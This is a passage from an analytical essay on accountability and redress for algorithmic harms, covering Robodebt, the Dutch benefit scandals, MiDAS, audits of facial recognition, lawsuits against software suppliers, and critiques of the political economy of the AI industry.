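The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended changes that would help future claimants. It said departments should tell Cabinet whether a proposal needs a change in the law, publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that an independent body should be able to audit automated decisions. The government says it accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. That count omits a 57th item on the commission's list, the repeal of the section that exempts Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. The anti-corruption commission says the changes to budget proposals and dealings with the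 Ombudsman are now in place.

### Three other public systems

In three other well-known cases, people also won money from the state, but by different routes.

| System | Who exposed it | Which forum acted | How long it took | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents, their lawyer, two MPs and journalists | Parliament | More than ten years from the first wrongful demands to the government's resignation in 2021 | The state, at least €30,000 to each recognised victim |
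| MiDAS, Michigan | Claimants, their lawyers and state auditors | State and federal courts | About ten years from launch in 2013 to approval of damages in 2024 | The state, US$20 million on top of refunds |
| DUO, Dutch student grants | Journalists | The education minister | About 17 months from exposure in 2023 to the promise of repayment | The state, about €61 million |

In the Dutch childcare scandal, the tax authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back because of a small mistake, such as a missing signature. One of its risk models treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. A bias audit could have caught that bias, but demands for full repayment would have ruined Dutch families as well. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld this harsh reading of the law until 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost.

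A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned a few weeks later. The same parties formed the next government, again with Mark Rutte as prime minister. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million, but the fine only moved money from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. Many parents waited years for officials to assess their full losses.

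Michigan's MiDAS software decided whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. It could spread a quarter's pay evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's pay, and then treat a mismatch with the pay a claimant had declared as fraud. The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided alone and found that 93 per cent were not fraud.

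Claimants sued in 2015, and the state argued that they had sued too late and could not claim damages. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that they could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution, and the state settled within months.

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents. It did not use ethnicity, but in 2023 journalists found that almost all the students whose lawyers they contacted had a migration background.

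DUO stopped using the profile and called in outside auditors, including the non-profit Algorithm Audit. DUO did not hold data on students' backgrounds, so Algorithm Audit used national statistics. Its report, *Preventing Prejudice* (2024), found that the checks had fallen disproportionately on students with a non-European migration background. The minister apologised, and in November 2024 the government promised to return fines and reclaimed grants to more than 10,000 students. They did not have to prove where they had lived, because DUO had selected them unlawfully.

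The Dutch case is the clearest example here of bias measurement leading to redress. In New York, by contrast, nobody has to act on a low impact ratio in a published hiring audit. Dutch law prohibits indirect discrimination that an agency cannot justify, and after the childcare scandal a minister would have found it hard to defend another suspicion score. The remedy was also simple to calculate, because the agency knew whom it had fined and how much they had paid.

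### Naming companies

Publicity can change a product without a lawsuit. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared error rates for each combination of sex and skin type. All three products had error rates below 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

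Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first study had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
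| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. In the second test, Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, still made the kind of errors that the three had made before. This is good evidence that public comparison made the named companies act, but it is not conclusive, because Amazon and Kairos had no earlier results and may have been improving too. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so some of the improvement may not have carried over to other faces.

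The software did improve, but the people it had misclassified received nothing, and the companies remained free to sell it. More accurate software can also make surveillance more effective, as Benjamin's example of the passbook camera suggests. The larger retreat came in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product, and Microsoft said that it would not sell to American police until there was a national law. The audits had given critics evidence, but it took a mass movement to shift the argument from how accurate the software was to whether it should be used.

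### Algorithmic reparation

Refunds return people to where they were before a system wronged them. Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang think this is not enough if people's earlier position was unjust. In *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021), they question neutrality as a goal, as Watson-Daniels does. They draw on Black feminist thought and critical race theory to argue that algorithms should help repair past injustice. That would sometimes mean favouring people whom institutions have held back, and sometimes not building the system, or dismantling it.

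Suppose a lender's software gives a low score to a woman with a good income but few savings. Her grandparents could not get a mortgage because official maps marked Black neighbourhoods as bad risks, so her family had no house to pass on. The score may predict defaults equally well for Black and white applicants, and so pass a fairness test. A reparative lender would count the missing savings less heavily or offer her better terms. Wonyoung So and colleagues develop this idea for American housing in *Beyond Fairness* (2022), which estimates what such repair would cost.

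The first difficulty is deciding who bears that cost. If more of these loans fail, the lender may pass the loss on to other borrowers, although governments drew up the maps and banks profited from them. A rule that favours a whole group may also help its better-off members most, because they were already closest to qualifying. A company could also adjust a few weights and announce that it had made amends, without admitting what it had done or giving anyone a say.

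A 2023 US Supreme Court ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina also creates a legal obstacle, because it makes building racial preferences into software riskier. But Pauline Kim, an American law professor, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that developers can often take race into account to remove a bias without giving anyone a preference. Her reasoning would allow developers to correct a faulty health algorithm, but probably not to carry out the full programme that Davis and colleagues propose.

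Their strongest point is that someone has to choose a baseline for redress, and that the position people were in just before the software arrived is not neutral. That does not mean an algorithm should make the repair. A legislature can compensate people openly, from public funds, after a debate about who owes what.

### Suing over software today

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI wrote that "adequate and accessible redress should be ensured" (quoted in *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), but such guidelines do not let anyone sue. In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm* (2026), Duha Ali asks how far the promises in these documents are already enforceable in American courts. She relies on older laws, such as those that let people sue over discrimination in lending and housing.

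The leading case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. A federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join the age discrimination claim. An applicant rejected by many employers may therefore be able to sue the software supplier once instead of suing each employer separately.

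None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. According to Ali, a 2026 ruling limited the plaintiffs' access to Workday's own bias tests, so they may have to measure the disparity themselves from whatever records the court orders the company to produce. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly let judges use the COMPAS risk score in sentencing, with warnings, even though the defendant could not see how it worked.

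Claims against suppliers can succeed. In 2024 the tenant-screening company SafeRent agreed to pay about US$2.3 million to settle a case brought by Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years, which did more for future tenants than the money. Enforcement in the United States now depends more on private lawsuits, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which rely on unequal results without proof of intent.

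In the European Union, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. That makes it harder for a benefits office to avoid the rules on such decisions by having a caseworker approve whatever the software suggests. New EU rules on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, will treat software as a product and can require companies to disclose evidence. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a job or benefit that someone was wrongly refused. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI that might have helped in such cases.

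### What tends to bring consequences

Redress was easiest to get when someone could show that the state had broken a definite rule. Robodebt's claimants had to persuade a court only that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income, not that averaging was unfair. DUO's students benefited from a clear ban on unjustified indirect discrimination.

Access to documents greatly increased the compensation for Robodebt. The compensation in the second settlement is more than four times the whole of the first, and the main change between them was that a royal commission had obtained the files. Acting together also mattered, because the scheme had kept running despite hundreds of individual victories at the tribunal. A benefits office could avoid repeating this by reviewing every similar case whenever one claimant wins an appeal, and by suspending debt recovery during the review.

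Money was easier to secure than personal consequences. Governments paid in all four public cases, so taxpayers bore the cost, including people whom the systems had wronged. For politicians and officials, the consequences were mostly damaged reputations or lost posts, often years later. Bovens would count these losses as consequences, but someone deciding whether to ignore a legal warning may reasonably expect to have left the job before anyone asks about it.

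These cases cannot show how often a fault leads to redress. They are famous because people exposed them and eventually won. Systems whose victims never found out, gave up or signed confidential settlements are missing, so the usual outcome is probably worse. Four cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. DUO's students may have been repaid quickly because of the audit, the law or the memory of the childcare scandal, and Robodebt's claimants might have waited much longer if the 2022 election had gone the other way.

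## Holding to account those who fund and build AI

Courts and parliaments have mostly held governments to account for the systems they used, and have occasionally held a supplier to account for the software it sold. But governments and suppliers don't alone decide which systems are available. A benefits office that wants a chatbot to answer claimants' questions will probably get one that relies on a model from one of a few large companies. Those companies depend in turn on investors, chip makers and the owners of data centres. The broadest claim in critical scholarship is that all of these must be held accountable. This goes further than Pasquale's second wave, in which critics ask whether a system should exist, but not necessarily who has the money and machines to build the next one.

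Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) make this claim in full in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, and add that much of the work on bias, safety and regulation helps the industry it ought to restrain. They presented the paper in June 2026 at the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing, to an audience that included many of the people they were criticising. Vertesi and boyd had also co-written the 2019 paper on the five traps of abstraction. In her blog post *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*, boyd (2026) summarised the thesis: "we won't create accountability by futzing with the technical affordances".

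### Network power

Political economy is the study of how politics, markets and society shape one another. Vertesi and colleagues use it to examine what they call the Project of AI, in which those who fund and develop AI arrange money, machines, labour and government policy to their own advantage.

They take the idea of network power from Manuel Castells, who studied how Rupert Murdoch built his media empire. Castells thought the most powerful people in an information society are those who can build networks and set their terms. "Programmers" decide what a network is for, and "switchers" connect networks, as a media owner might connect broadcasters with politicians and banks.

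Cloud computing companies used to sell their services to AI companies at arm's length, but now they also invest in these customers, form partnerships with them or buy them. Microsoft and OpenAI are partners as well as rivals. New companies that seem to challenge the tech giants often rely on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for computing, capital and software tools, so the giants profit from their success. Companies also trade chips, investments and access to data centres with one another. For example, if a chip maker invests US$10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on the investor's chips, the chip maker reports higher sales and the AI company looks well funded, though no outside customer has paid for anything yet.

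Such a network is hard to hold to account because its members can move activities out of a regulator's reach. A company can send data-labelling work to another country, or describe itself in a way that avoids existing rules, as Uber did when it called itself a "transportation network company". The chief executive may be the wrong person to question, since directors who represent investors limit what he can do, although some founders keep control through special shares. Nissenbaum's problem of many hands is worse here because the people involved work for a dozen organisations, so Bovens's solution of holding the whole organisation to account doesn't work.

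### Five decoys

Vertesi and colleagues define decoys as activities that serve the Project of AI through misdirection. A decoy draws attention away from the network and recruits people, including critics, to help build it. Companies create some decoys on purpose, but well-meaning opponents create others.

The *ontological decoy* is the endless argument about what AI is. Companies benefit from keeping the word vague because they can attach it to almost anything. In 2023 many entrepreneurs, academics and charities found they had to present their work as advancing AI, or as criticising it, to get funding. Either way, AI took up more of the money and attention. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* makes a related point, that rebutting false claims about what language models can do is important but often has little to do with the most pressing problems.

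The *inevitability decoy* is the idea that AI's future is already settled. The usual example is the supposed race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. If somebody is bound to build it, a government has a reason to subsidise data centres and dismiss objections. Vertesi and colleagues think participatory design can have the same effect, because residents who help make a system fairer also help bring it about. Delgado and colleagues' review gives this some support, since participants could not rule out AI in any of the 80 projects.

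The *disruption decoy* is the debate over how many jobs AI will replace. Some companies use AI as an excuse for ordinary restructuring, such as laying people off and moving their work to countries with cheaper labour and less oversight. A researcher who studies only how the remaining staff use the new software would miss this. Vertesi and colleagues add that the industry dislikes being disrupted itself. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in 2025 that undercut the expensive American approach, many American companies and investors tried to shut it out.

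The *safety decoy* concerns the danger that AI could destroy humanity. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would "operate as if these risks are existential", and it kept building the technology. Vertesi and colleagues object that such warnings make the companies look best placed to manage the danger, although they will suffer least from AI's harms. Rival companies can also each use the word "safety" to suit themselves. In early 2026 Anthropic publicised its refusal to remove people from certain weapons decisions, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, assured the public that the US Department of War would follow his company's safety principles.

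Altman also provides the main example of the *regulatory decoy*. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license AI developers. Large companies can benefit from rules they help to write, because newcomers find them harder to follow. Altman later also supported the Trump administration's promise to remove barriers to AI. Vertesi and colleagues also criticise the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI as a product and often lets companies assess their own risks.

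### Reform as one strategy among several

*Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (Balch, 2024) reaches a similar diagnosis but leaves more room for reform. It uses the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's distinction between three kinds of power: economic power comes from controlling resources, state power from making and enforcing rules, and social power from people acting together voluntarily. In a just society, social power would direct the other two. Balch argues that economic power dominates in AI. Big companies own the best hardware, lobby governments, and run or fund even the free software that most developers use, such as Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow.

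He illustrates the alternatives with the example of researchers designing software to distribute a food bank's supplies. Their first version serves as many people as possible by giving nearly everyone the bare minimum, and gives the rest to the last person in the queue. Reformers would make the shares fair, explain them and let people dispute them. A more ambitious team would involve the food bank's users and ask whether something other than software would reduce undernutrition more. The most radical approach is to change the conditions that leave people short of food, such as unequal incomes or the way donors fund food banks.

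Balch thinks each strategy is weak alone and they work better together. On this view, correcting an algorithm is incomplete but not a trick. He offers a theory and no new data, so he cannot show how much stronger economic power is than the other two. He also goes too far in suggesting that all efforts to improve algorithms have arguably failed. Amsterdam's caution over Smart Check, for example, kept a biased model out of routine use.

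### What staff can say inside companies

Some of the people best placed to question AI companies work for them. In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) focuses on whose objections their colleagues take seriously. Epistemic power is the power to decide what counts as knowledge. Between early 2021 and late 2023, he interviewed 75 researchers, developers, open-source contributors and activists. Most worked in companies, and most were in North America or Europe. Fifty-seven identified as men, 13 as women and four as non-binary, and one declined to answer. He adapted his questions to each person, and most interviews lasted about an hour.

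Many participants thought of ethics as a chore. Before releasing a system, engineers often had to fill in questionnaires and model cards, which are short documents describing what a model is for and how well it works. One engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the release process for one product and then had to do it for all the others. Another disliked that two people might fill in the same card differently, so his team was trying to automate the task. Automation would make the cards more consistent but would also remove disagreements that might have revealed a problem.

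A woman of colour who worked on virtual reality noticed that the device showed her with white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for controls that someone with one hand could use. She first cited research suggesting that diversity would bring users back. When that failed, she described her own experience. Her colleagues told her that "nobody asked for it" and made the hands grey.

Widder concludes that technology companies respect numbers more than experience, and that ethics teams that rely on numbers to gain influence may lead companies to respect experience even less. This story only partly supports him, because her published research failed too. The team seems to have meant that no paying customer had asked, which better fits Balch's emphasis on economic power.

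The interviews cannot show how often companies ignore such complaints. Widder chose participants for their variety and found others through them, and some spoke to him after their employers had failed to act on their concerns. He acknowledges that numbers can have influence, as when witnesses cited the *Gender Shades* results before the US Congress. He suggests "humble technical practices", in which researchers say openly what their figures cannot show and direct people to those with experience of the problem. These practices would be easy to adopt, but they wouldn't protect anyone's job. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, lost hers at Google in 2020 while trying to publish a paper on the biases and environmental harms of large language models.

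### What would count against the decoy argument

The facts in the decoy argument are better established than its conclusions. Other researchers and journalists have documented AI companies' investments in one another and their reliance on a few cloud providers, and Altman's testimony is public. Vertesi and colleagues collected no new data. They infer from these facts that the companies are engaged in a common project and that critics help to sustain it. But companies might invest in one another simply because AI is expensive, and researchers who stopped measuring bias might not study finance instead.

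If work on bias, safety and regulation can all be decoys, it is also hard to say what would show that a piece of work is not one. Vertesi and colleagues provide no test. They say that decoys need not be deliberate, and that even attention to urgent matters such as chatbot-assisted suicide becomes part of the Project. A company would then confirm the theory whether it ignored its critics or listened to them. But they also praise the EU's Digital Markets Act, while acknowledging that the EU wants it to help European companies build AI. Helping somebody to build AI therefore can't be enough to make something a decoy.

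A fairer test would look at what happened to the companies or agencies concerned.

| Kind of work | What would suggest a decoy | What would suggest it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring bias | The owner corrects the figure, expands the system and answers no other questions | The figure leads someone to stop the system or open the owner's records |
| Safety research | A company advertises the research but never changes its plans because of it | The findings delay or stop a profitable product |
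| Regulation | Large companies gain customers because small rivals cannot afford to comply | Large companies have to justify their conduct or give up something valuable |

By this test, Amsterdam's measurements were not a decoy, because they helped to end Smart Check. New York's hiring audits look much more like one, since an employer can publish a low ratio and carry on as before. The EU's fundamental rights assessment is a mixed case. Deployers assess themselves, but industry tried to have the duty removed or replaced, which is unlikely if the duty served companies well. These examples suggest that "decoy" is useful for describing particular projects but not whole fields.

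Researchers could also test whether decoys distract people. The closest evidence is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it, but those people still worried more about present problems such as bias and job losses.

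A reply from the safety side, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, takes this as proof that the common complaint about distraction is false. The experiments are good evidence about public opinion, but funders and legislators have limited money and time and may behave differently. The experiments also compared fear of extinction with concern about bias and jobs, which Vertesi and colleagues regard as possible distractions too. To test their argument, researchers would have to measure whether reading about any of these topics makes people less interested in who owns the AI companies.

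Safety researchers can also fairly answer that a company can profit from a true warning. Vertesi and colleagues explain who gains from talk of extinction, but they do not show that the danger is small. They also treat the capabilities of AI as less important than the network behind it, a view that becomes harder to defend as the systems become more capable.

Many safety researchers share the worry about unchecked companies. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) criticises the largest firms for pursuing AGI with "few structural checks". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that both fields were concerned about weak governance. Yet they classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged from the other field, and only 32 as openly hostile to it. The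 language model they used to sort the papers may have misplaced some, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much. They recommend that the two fields work together on shared problems. Kasirzadeh is also affiliated with Google DeepMind, part of one of the companies that Vertesi and colleagues want to hold to account.

### People who need a remedy now

A claimant whose payments have stopped cannot wait for governments to reorganise the technology industry. Robodebt's victims needed someone to cancel their debts and return their money, and breaking up Microsoft would not have done that. The scheme also relied on simple arithmetic, so officials did not need a company like OpenAI to run it.

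Vertesi and colleagues accept part of this objection. They call particular harms reprehensible and say they don't want to belittle work on them. But they describe the political economy of AI as the most urgent issue the technology raises, and researchers who believe that may leave claimants' cases to others.

Critical scholars have reason to pay attention to individual cases, which often reveal who holds power. The dispute over Houston's teacher scores, for example, showed how much the school district depended on its supplier. But a remedy for one system can leave the wider practice in place, as happened when the Los Angeles police replaced PredPol.

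### Contracts, unions, competition law and data centres

Vertesi and colleagues mostly recommend further research. They want scholars to study the physical infrastructure of AI, the way investors shape the technology, and the movement of data, workers and money between countries. They also urge scholars to work across disciplines, since no single field has the solution. They briefly suggest higher taxes on capital gains, fewer tax loopholes for investors and stricter enforcement of competition law. They prefer the Digital Markets Act to the AI Act because it governs how powerful "gatekeeper" companies treat other businesses.

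Public bodies can also use their contracts to help hold suppliers to account. The benefits office could require a supplier to disclose its main owners and the companies whose models and computers it depends on. A parliamentary committee would then know whom to summon, although disclosure alone would not make anyone accountable by Bovens's definition. The office could also insist on access for auditors and on the right to move its data to another supplier, since it cannot credibly threaten to leave if leaving would stop payments to claimants. A single office has little influence over a very large company, so several might need to buy together.

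Balch suggests collective bargaining as a way for people to gain influence over companies. The woman with the white hands worried about seeming "intense" if she pressed her point. A union could have raised it for her, and could also negotiate protection for staff who object to a product. But unions represent employees, who may not want their company to lose a profitable contract for the sake of people outside it.

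Competition law is already having consequences for AI companies. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp while it investigated whether shutting them out had broken the law. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta had tried to satisfy the Commission by offering rivals access for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee too high for them to survive. Meta said it would appeal. If it disobeys the order, it risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue. In the full decision, summarised in MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejects Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion.

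This comes close to Bovens's definition of accountability, since Meta had to justify itself to a body that could judge and punish it. But the Commission was protecting competitors. Meta complained, with some justification, that the order would give OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies a free service. More competition may give WhatsApp's users a better choice of chatbots, but it doesn't help a person whom a benefits office has wrongly flagged.

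Limits on data centres have had a more direct effect on what companies can build. In July 2026 New York became the first American state to pause new hyperscale (very large) data centres. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that by December a stricter bill was on its way to the governor. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). San Jose, in Silicon Valley, followed in November with a temporary ban while it writes new standards, according to *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium* (Menconi, 2026).

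Voters have supported such limits by wide margins. Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by 4 November 2026 favoured tighter control. Edmond, Oklahoma, has since extended its pause on accepting applications to build or expand data centres until the end of June 2027. Boise, Idaho, also imposed a moratorium, but it has not yet stopped anything because nobody had applied to build a very large data centre there.

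These limits work because a company needs land, electricity and usually a permit to build a data centre, so local people have something to refuse. But many of the pauses are temporary, and a company that one city turns away can try another. The councils were also mainly concerned with electricity, water, noise and pollution, so a company that satisfies them on those points can still use the building to run systems such as fraud scores.
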